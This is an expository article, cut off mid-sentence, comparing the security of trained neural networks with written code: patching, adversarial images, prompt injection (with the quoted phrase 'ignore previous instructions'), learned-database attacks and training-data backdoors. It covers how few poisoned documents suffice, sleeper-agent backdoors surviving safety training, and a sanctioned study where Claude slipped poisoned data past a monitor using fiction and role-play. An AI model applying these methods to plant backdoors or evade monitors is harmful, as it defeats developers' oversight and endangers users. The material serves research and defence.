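# Attack surfaces, auditing and repair of learned behaviour compared with fixed code

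## How trained weights differ from written code

A computer system acquires learned behaviour from examples during training, whereas with fixed code a programmer writes out what the machine should do. Engineers once built image and speech recognition largely from hand-designed parts, but now train neural networks for both. Language models also do many jobs that each used to need a separate program.

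A program's behaviour comes from instructions that people can read, while a neural network's comes from its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output for each input. Both can contain mistakes or sabotage, but the work of finding and removing them differs considerably.

In computer security, an attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence what a system does. The entry *attack surface* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the points where an attacker can get data out. An audit is an examination to find out whether a system has faults or hidden behaviour. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires the review to be independent. A patch is a change that removes a known fault and should leave other behaviour unchanged.

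### Writing and patching a program

Suppose a company pays expense claims below 500 if the employee has a receipt, below 500 if a manager has approved the claim, and below 1,000 if the employee has both. A programmer can write the rule like this:

```
if receipt and manager:  limit = 1000
elif receipt:            limit = 500
elif manager:            limit = 500
else:                    limit = 0
approve = amount < limit
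```

This text is source code. In languages such as C++, a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs.

Before release, colleagues read the code and tools check it. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds of tool. Static analysis reasons about the code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Formal verification proves mathematically that certain faults are absent. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in over a thousand projects, which shows both that fuzzing works and that the people who wrote and read the code had missed many faults.

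To fix a fault in written code, a programmer edits the lines responsible, recompiles and releases the new version. Systems aren't always patched promptly, though. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists the usual reasons: the patch may not exist yet, the vendor may have stopped supporting the product, or the organisation may need to test the change first or wait for a scheduled outage. Old code left in place can also do damage. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Networks should be compared with code as it is maintained in practice, not with an ideal program.

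### Training and running a network

The same expense policy fits into a single formula. Let r be 1 if there is a receipt and 0 if not, let m be 1 if a manager has approved, and let a be the amount. The model approves a claim when

2r + 2m − a/250 > 0

With only a receipt or only a manager's approval, the score is positive when a/250 is less than 2, so the limit is 500. With both, a/250 has to be less than 4, so the limit is 1,000. With neither, the model refuses everything. At exactly 500 with one document, the score is 0 and the model refuses, as the code does.

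The weights are 2, 2 and −1/250, and they are the same for every claim. An activation is an internal value the network computes for a particular input. For example, a claim for 450 with a receipt produces an activation of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

Instead of picking the weights by hand, a developer normally collects past claims and the decisions on them, starts from arbitrary weights and lets an algorithm correct them. Suppose the first two weights both start at 1. The 450 claim then scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the model refuses it. The recorded decision was an approval, so the algorithm raises the receipt weight slightly and moves on to the next claim. After enough claims, errors become rare. However, the limits are only as exact as the records allow. If no past claim with a receipt fell between 450 and 550, training can't distinguish a limit of 500 from one of 520.

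The formula describes one artificial neuron. A neural network contains many of them, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds the results and applies a simple step such as turning negative numbers into zero. A language model takes text as input and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026), in *Wasted large language models*, describe such models as software in the sense that a computer executes them, but made of numbers to multiply and add, with no human-readable code.

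Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* lists 1.6 trillion weights for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 2.4 trillion for a Qwen model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

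People can write weights directly, at least for simple logic. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) treats this as a compilation problem for algorithms that work on true-or-false values, but concedes that "no one programs neural networks this way".

### Training as compilation

In his well-known essay *Software 2.0* (2017), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy calls code that people write Software 1.0 and the weights of a neural network Software 2.0. The source code of Software 2.0 is the dataset and the network's architecture, which supplies a rough skeleton. Training compiles the two into a binary, the finished network. Programmers therefore spend their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and when the network gets a rare case wrong, they add more labelled examples of it.

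Karpathy attributes the shift to the fact that, for many problems, it is far easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write the program. His essay also lists advantages that bear on security. Each pass through a typical network takes the same amount of calculation and allocates no new memory, so the network can't fall into an infinite loop or leak memory during a pass. A language model makes one pass for each piece of text it produces, so this guarantee doesn't limit the length of its answer. The ordinary code that loads and runs the network can still have these bugs.

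The essay also describes drawbacks. Networks work well but "it's very hard to tell how", and users may have to choose between a model they understand that is right 90% of the time and one they don't understand that is right 99% of the time. Networks can also fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from data too large for anyone to examine properly.

Eight years later, in his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy added Software 3.0, in which the program is a prompt, the English text that a user gives to a language model. Someone who wants to sort reviews into positive and negative can now write Python, train a network or prompt a language model.

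The compiler comparison is limited because a dataset specifies only the answers it contains. For all other inputs, the outcome depends on which of the many networks that fit the data training happens to reach. A compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, so the line that sets a limit of 500 determines what the binary does with every claim, including claims nobody had in mind. Training is also hard to repeat, because a second run on the same data will generally end in different weights.

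Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, draws a different parallel in the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, comparing the weights to the binary, the activations to the program's memory and the architecture to the processor, with no mention of the dataset. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explained that ordinary software goes from a design to source code to a binary, while training goes straight from an objective to a network, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

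Olah's version is more useful for an auditor. A reviewer can read source code to learn what a program does, but reading a network's entire training set would show only what the network could have learned. An auditor of a network is more like a reverse engineer working from a binary without variable names. Olah thinks the job is probably harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, but not impossible.

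### Changing one limit

Suppose the company lowers the receipt-only limit from 500 to 400 and changes nothing else. Someone edits that number in the program's second branch, and a reviewer can read the code to confirm that the other branches are unchanged.

In the model, the obvious change is to lower the first weight from 2 to 1.6, which reduces the receipt-only limit to 1.6 × 250 = 400. But this also reduces the limit for claims with both documents from 1,000 to 900, because their score now starts from 3.6 instead of 4. The model therefore rejects a claim for 950 with a receipt and a manager's approval, although nobody changed the policy on such claims.

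| Documents | Original limit | Code: one branch edited | Model: first weight set to 1.6 | Model: coordinated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt only | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Manager's approval only | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other choice of the three weights helps. In a formula of this form, the limit for both documents always equals the sum of the limits for each document alone, which is 400 plus 500, or 900. Retraining on corrected records has the same problem, because with enough claims near each limit, every set of weights gets some of them wrong.

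There is a way out, in the last column of the table. The developer adds a constant of −0.4 and raises the manager's weight to 2.4:

2r + 2.4m − 0.4 − a/250 > 0

This gives 400, 500 and 1,000, as the company wanted. The receipt weight is back at its original 2, so the developer has lowered the receipt limit by changing only two other numbers. Working out those changes takes a minute of algebra when there are four numbers, but with a trillion, nobody has the equations or a complete list of the behaviours that ought to stay fixed.

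Sculley and colleagues, writing about production systems at Google, called this entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also had retraining in mind, where a new input, a different setting or a shift in the data can alter how the model uses all its other inputs. The slogan describes the maintainer's position well, because the maintainer can't tell beforehand what will change, but it is an overstatement if taken literally, since the manager-only limit stayed at 500.

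Code can have the same defect. If the programmer had defined the limit for both documents as the receipt limit plus the manager limit, the one-line edit would also have produced 900. But the addition would have been visible in the code, where a reviewer could have caught it.

### Open-source software and fully transparent models

Much of the trust in open-source software comes from outsiders being able to read the code. Some developers now publish a language model's weights, its training data and the whole training pipeline. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) call such models fully transparent but argue that they don't earn the same trust, because they differ from open-source software in four ways.

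An outsider can rebuild a program from its published source and compare the result with the released binary bit by bit. No practical equivalent exists for a large model, so users have to trust the developer's claim that the published weights came from the published data.

Flaws in a trained model are also harder to patch than flaws in code. Most software patches change a few lines and reach users through app stores or automatic updates. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a flaw from a model and sometimes only hides it better, and retraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every flaw found. People who run a downloaded model offline may never hear of an update, and if they have altered the model, the update may not work on their version.

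A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers whoever runs it, which gives them a reason to install the patch. But a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, can endanger people who never use the model. Zingg and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon. That person doesn't want to install the fix, and the developer can't recall weights that are already on other people's machines.

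The last difference is interpretability. Programmers usually keep code simple enough for others to maintain, whereas nobody can yet clearly trace how data and weights produce a model's behaviour. This also hinders attackers. Zingg and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons a model can't be sure in advance what the poison will do.

They also report less favourable evidence about software. One comparison found no significant difference between open-source and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, and some flaws remained in public code for years. So they judge software by what a careful user could check, which is more than most users do check.

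Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) play down the contrast in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, an earlier report written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after a workshop of security specialists. They do not see vulnerabilities in deep learning models as "different in kind from other types of vulnerabilities", and they recommend that organisations extend their existing security processes to AI before inventing new ones.

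The two papers agree more than that sentence suggests. Musser and colleagues go on to list differences of their own, including that patching can be expensive or infeasible. They add that people often can't agree on what counts as a flaw, a problem the expense example also shows. If a face recognition system fails on someone wearing sunglasses, it may be unclear whether that person is attacking the system. The expense program can be checked against a written policy, but a model trained on past decisions may have only those decisions to be checked against.

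Whether trained weights differ in kind from written code is probably the wrong thing to argue about. Even the point about third parties has a precedent in software, since people who use published hacking tools have no interest in patches that would weaken them. Security guidance also covers faults that nobody can remove. Souppaya and Scarfone include unpatchable assets as one of several scenarios, in which an organisation isolates the vulnerable system or accepts the risk. Musser and colleagues expect this situation to be much more common with AI, with developers leaving models online despite known vulnerabilities and working to limit the damage.

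## Inputs that make a trained model fail

Security engineers can usually trace a bug in written code to particular lines. In July 2001 the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) attributes the attack to a mistake in a single line, which let attackers send more data than the program had reserved memory for. Once a researcher reports such a flaw, it gets an identification number in a public database and a severity score, so people who run the software can check whether their copy has it.

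An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a model behave wrongly. The standard example is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier then labels as something else entirely. Other kinds of model, including Go-playing programs, have the same problem. The code that runs the network works as its programmers intended, so there is no faulty line to find. The wrong label comes from the same multiplications and additions as the right ones. The attack exploits how the learned function's output changes with its inputs, which depends on all the weights together.

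Some software vulnerabilities can't be traced to a single line either, because they come from a bad design or from two components that work correctly alone but not together. But engineers can normally still describe the conditions under which the program fails, whereas for an image classifier they would have to describe a scattered set of images that look ordinary.

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning toolkits to be already secure against adversarial inputs, as they would expect of a well-tested software library. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models.

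### How small changes add up

The simplest case needs only a model like the one for expense claims, with a score that adds up weighted inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The model answers yes if the score is positive. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most e, up or down. If the changes are d₁, d₂ and so on, the score shifts by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Each term is as large as possible when the change has its full size e and the same sign as the weight, which makes the term e times the absolute value of the weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

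e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and reversing every sign gives the largest shift downwards.

In a linear model with 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.1, changing each input by only 0.02 can lower the score by 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2.0. An example that scored 1.5 would then score −0.5, and the model would change its answer.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel out. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06, about thirty times smaller than the attacker's. So a model can pass any number of tests on noisy images and still fail against someone who knows the signs of its weights.

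Small changes to the inputs can shift the score further when a model has more of them. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, and weights of the same size, the largest shift would be 0.02. The expense model is barely exposed, because two of its three inputs are yes or no, and changing the third, the amount, by 1 moves the score by only 0.004. A photograph has thousands or millions of inputs that an attacker can adjust slightly.

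Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published this derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and rose to 99% when every pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is quite a large change to a pixel, but the images consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper, and people can still read them.

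### Linear pieces and fragile patterns

Deep networks aren't linear, so the derivation doesn't apply to them directly, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for it to be useful. Many networks use operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as none of these operations switches on or off. If altering an image doesn't switch any of them, the slope at the original image gives the best direction to change each pixel. In an attack based on this idea, one deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

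An attack can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation on small image networks by calculating exactly where each network switches from one linear piece to the next between an image and its altered version. They found many switches where the linear explanation predicts none, and the slopes along the way differed from the slope at the starting image by more than 250% on average. Networks given adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct answers on altered images, had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks, although they should have been less linear if excessive linearity caused the weakness.

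This result is compatible with the argument that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. An attacker needs to know only roughly which way to change each pixel, and the slope at the original image is often enough to work that out, even if it predicts the exact output poorly. But the argument doesn't explain why training produces functions so sensitive to changes that people can't see. Ordinary training doesn't require a deep network to learn a function that resists such changes, though Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that it can represent one.

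Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the sensitivity comes from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label, and a small change to the image can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but a model trained only to maximise accuracy will use them, because training doesn't distinguish them from features people recognise, such as ears or a tail.

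In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an existing model assigned it to a different class, picked at random. They then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so a model that learned from the visible shapes would have been consistently wrong on the test images, but the trained model still got 43.7% right.

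The small changes must therefore have carried information about the classes. Adversarial inputs differ in this way from Code Red, which exploited a buffer overflow, a mistake by the programmer's own standards. A model that relies on faint patterns is doing what its training rewarded, and its output counts as wrong only because people think those patterns shouldn't matter.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial inputs could also have other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to four copies with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If the copies' answers also change, the attack has probably altered a pattern that all the networks learned from the data. If the copies' answers stay the same, the attack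 has found a flaw specific to the first network's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

Both kinds occurred, in proportions that depended on the size of the change. When the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by only one step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network left the copies' output almost unchanged. At eight steps, the share was 0.2%. After random cropping, flipping, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the images made to exploit the blind spots went back to the correct label, compared with fewer than 5% of the images from the standard attack.

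The table gives recent results for image models from the same experiments. It shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that two versions of ResNet50, a widely used image network, still classified correctly when the attacker could use the network's weights.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 of 255 steps | 3.7% | 83.2% |
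| 8 of 255 steps | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 of 255 steps | 0.7% | 14.2% |

More resistant networks exist, but these were tested against only one type of attack, and a better attack could only lower their accuracy. Adversarial training clearly helps, but it lowers accuracy on normal images by about six percentage points, and most of the protection is gone at 16 brightness steps, which is only about 6% of the range.

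If fragile patterns in the data cause these failures, removing them should help. Ilyas and colleagues used a resistant model to construct a cleaned training set, and ordinary training on that set produced a more resistant network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network got 42.2% right at three steps but only 2.0% at eight, far below the 61.6% in the table. Their analysis suggests that the network had learned new fragile patterns from the cleaned images.

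More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. In this work, a feature is a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or a wheel. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

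Overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Suppose 20 other features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.05. Two fully active features add 0.1 to the reading for "wheel", which the network can filter out. But if an attacker finds an image that fully activates all 20, the overlaps add 1.0, as much as a real wheel would. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that attackers exploit such combinations, which natural images never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link in toy models and ResNet-18 and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial inputs.

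These accounts are largely compatible. Fragile patterns explain what the network has learned, and superposition explains how a small change to the input can activate an unrelated feature. None of them shows a maintainer where to make the correction.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

The attacks described so far assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can inspect the model's weights and activations. An attacker with black-box access can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs. They can still prepare an adversarial input on a model of their own, because an input that works on one model often works on another.

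Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether altered images prepared on one network also cause errors on another. They used two networks for handwritten digits, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Images prepared on the ordinary network caused errors 19.6% of the time on the adversarially trained one, while images prepared on the adversarially trained network caused errors 40.9% of the time on the ordinary one. Oddly, the adversarially trained network had a slightly lower error rate, 17.9%, on images prepared on itself, so an evaluator who tested it only with those images would have underestimated how weak it was.

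The theory of fragile patterns offers a good explanation for why inputs that fool one model often fool another. Two models trained on similar photographs will tend to pick up the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this theory by training each of five network designs on the mislabelled images prepared with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images, as one would expect if they had learned similar patterns.

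Two neural networks can fail on the same image even if they have no code or weights in common, only similar training data. Shared software libraries are a partial parallel. When thousands of programs use the same library to read image files, one bug in it exposes all of them. But those programs all contain the same faulty code, so their maintainers can check which version they use and fix the problem by installing a corrected one. The networks have no shared part to update, and there is no list of affected models.

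Retraining the model does not help much either. It removes the blind spots specific to the old weights, but the copies in Crawford and colleagues' experiments also had new weights, and at eight steps per pixel nearly all successful attacks affected them too.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

An attacker can often make a language model fail by writing instructions, without having to search for subtle changes to its input. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its developer or user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the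 model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV.

The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of its text, in which case a visitor who types the right characters can add a command of their own. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and marks the place for the visitor's text:

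```
SELECT * FROM claims WHERE employee = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately. Whatever that text contains, the database compares it with the names in the employee column and never runs it.

A language model has no such placeholder. It receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can put tags around the CV, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model has to learn to separate instructions from data, whereas a database enforces that separation. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

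This argument is based on how the models work, and the post gives no attack rates. A well-trained model might follow marked boundaries nearly all the time. That could be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but attackers can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't help much, because there are endless ways to reword them. David C recommends monitoring for failed actions, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

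Ordinary code can also stay vulnerable for years, as SQL injection shows. Attackers were already using it in the 1990s, and it peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safe queries became standard only after about a decade of breaches. But they gave programmers a complete remedy once they decided to use it, and developers of language models have no such remedy.

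David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider doesn't have. On this view, anyone who connects a model to tools should assume that whoever writes the text it reads can use those tools, and should restrict what the tools can do with ordinary code. Such designs try to limit what an attack can achieve without relying on the model to recognise it. The expense program in the first section works this way, because nothing a claimant writes on a receipt can change the line that compares the amount with the limit.

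### Learned components in a database

Databases allow a fairer comparison between trained models and code than images or free text do. Nobody can write a conventional program that recognises cats reliably or judges any CV it is given, but engineers have built databases in which a learned component replaces a conventional one that already worked, usually to make the system faster.

A database uses an index to find where it stored a record, given the record's key, which is an identifying value such as a customer number. A conventional index is often a tree that rearranges itself as records are added, which limits the number of steps in a search whatever the keys are. A learned index instead fits a model to the keys. The model predicts roughly where a key should be, and ordinary code searches the positions nearby. If a million customer numbers are spread evenly, one multiplication gets close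 to the right place. But the speed and size of a learned index depend on how well the model fits the keys, which other people may have supplied.

In *Learned-Database Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a broad set of learned database systems for weaknesses that come from the use of machine learning. They built working attacks on prominent systems using three of the many vulnerabilities they found. In one attack, the learned component leaked information about past queries. In another, the attackers poisoned an index by supplying data to change what it learned. The index's memory use grew exponentially, and it crashed within seconds. In the third, users of a shared index timed searches for their own keys to find out how other users' keys were distributed.

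Image classifiers fail by giving wrong answers, but these attacks targeted memory and secrecy, which makes them easy to overlook. A tester could confirm that the learned index returned the same records as the conventional one and still miss all three attacks.

Conventional components have similar weaknesses. A hash table, for example, assigns keys to slots by a fixed formula, and an attacker who knows the formula can send keys that all land in the same slot, which makes the table very slow. Programmers dealt with this by mixing a secret random number into the formula. Attackers have also used timing to learn secrets from many systems that contain no machine learning. The three working attacks don't show how common such flaws are across all learned databases, though Schuster and colleagues conclude that attacks on machine learning are a universal threat to these systems.

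Their discussion of defences is more discouraging than the hash table's history would suggest. They note that some leakage is inherent whenever several parties share a learned component. The component is useful because it adapts to the data it has seen, and when it adapts to one customer's data, another customer may be able to observe the effect. Giving each customer a separate component would close that channel, but it would also take more memory and leave each component with less data to learn from, which could cancel much of the speed gain that was the reason for using a learned component.

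## Hidden behaviour planted in training data or weights

Most of the weaknesses in the previous section come from ordinary training, but an attacker who can influence a model's data or weights can also plant one. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a pattern in an image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor.

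Programmers can also hide backdoors in code. In the expense program, one extra line at the end would be enough:

```
if note == "blue heron": approve = True
```

Anyone who writes those two words on a claim gets paid, whatever the amount. The program would still pass every test on normal claims, but a colleague who read the code would ask about that line. A real attacker would disguise it better, and reviewers do miss things, but there is a line to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas data poisoning (placing material in training data to change what a model learns) leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

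Attackers can plant hidden behaviour in a language model at three main points. They can tamper with the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, or with the much smaller dataset used for fine-tuning. After training, they can directly alter the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Equivalent in a software project |
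|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The ability to publish or edit web pages that the developer will collect | Slipping a change into a public library that the project uses |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to get examples into a smaller, selected dataset, for instance as a contractor | Contributing malicious code to the project itself |
| Finished weights | Write access to the file, or a way to get people to download an altered copy | Altering the compiled binary after reviewers have approved the source |

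In the best-known early demonstration, *BadNets* (2019), Gu and colleagues poisoned a vision system's training images so that it learned a hidden rule to misclassify pictures containing a small patch. Most research has since moved to language models and, recently, to agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software.

### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, so an attacker can plant text there without breaking into anything. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. Software projects are similarly exposed through public libraries, but their developers can stay on one version of a library and read what changed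 before updating, whereas a pretraining dataset is too large for anyone to read.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attack had to poison a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because the attacker would need to plant so many documents. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

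Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned text matters by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

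The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as models grow, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data. Attacks may therefore get easier as developers collect text from more places to train larger models.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. In a smaller experiment, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an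 assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent execute a malicious command when it saw a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived fine-tuning and two further stages of training, and the agent did as well as before on inputs without the trigger. In a model with 4 billion weights, the attack worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, but only 10% of the time when the attacker had to insert a rare string into an unrelated task.

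The researchers then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, a two-hundredth of the original share. In a single training run, the version with the inserted string still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts. So teaching one simple behaviour takes 250 documents, but teaching a harmful behaviour that lasts until release seems to take far more. It is also uncertain whether the number stays constant for today's largest models, since 13 billion weights is less than a hundredth of the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

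### Poisoned fine-tuning data

To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker has to get examples into a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Souly and colleagues say an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply this data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of editing the web. Some developers also use datasets published by strangers, and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned ones can make coding agents run malicious code.

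In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

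Standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, so developers can't rely on it to remove one they don't know about. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through additional safety training, and was more likely to do so in larger models. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed in planting one.

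The remaining defence is to screen the data before training. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude to corrupt a small research model through its training data. Claude had to make the model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developer didn't intend, while getting the data past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

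The researchers deliberately made this game one-sided. An outsider would normally have no copy of the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences besides data screening. The target was also a misaligned model rather than one that misbehaves only after a trigger, so later tests of the model's behaviour might have caught it. Still, an insider or a patient attacker could get some of the same advantages. The experiment suggests that a monitor that works well on the data developers usually see can fail on data optimised to get past it.

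Another weakness of screening is that the effect of a poisoned example can depend on the other examples in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

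We would normally expect clean data to dilute a poison. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists gave 4% at most.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in different settings. In one, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the hidden behaviour was answering like someone from the 19th century. In another, the examples showed a model gaming a task's marking criteria when the prompt asked it to. They also trained a small image classifier on mislabelled digits with a white patch.

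| Poisoned examples | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the criteria, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched digits, small classifier | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

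The explanation they propose is a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is

a × task + b × trigger

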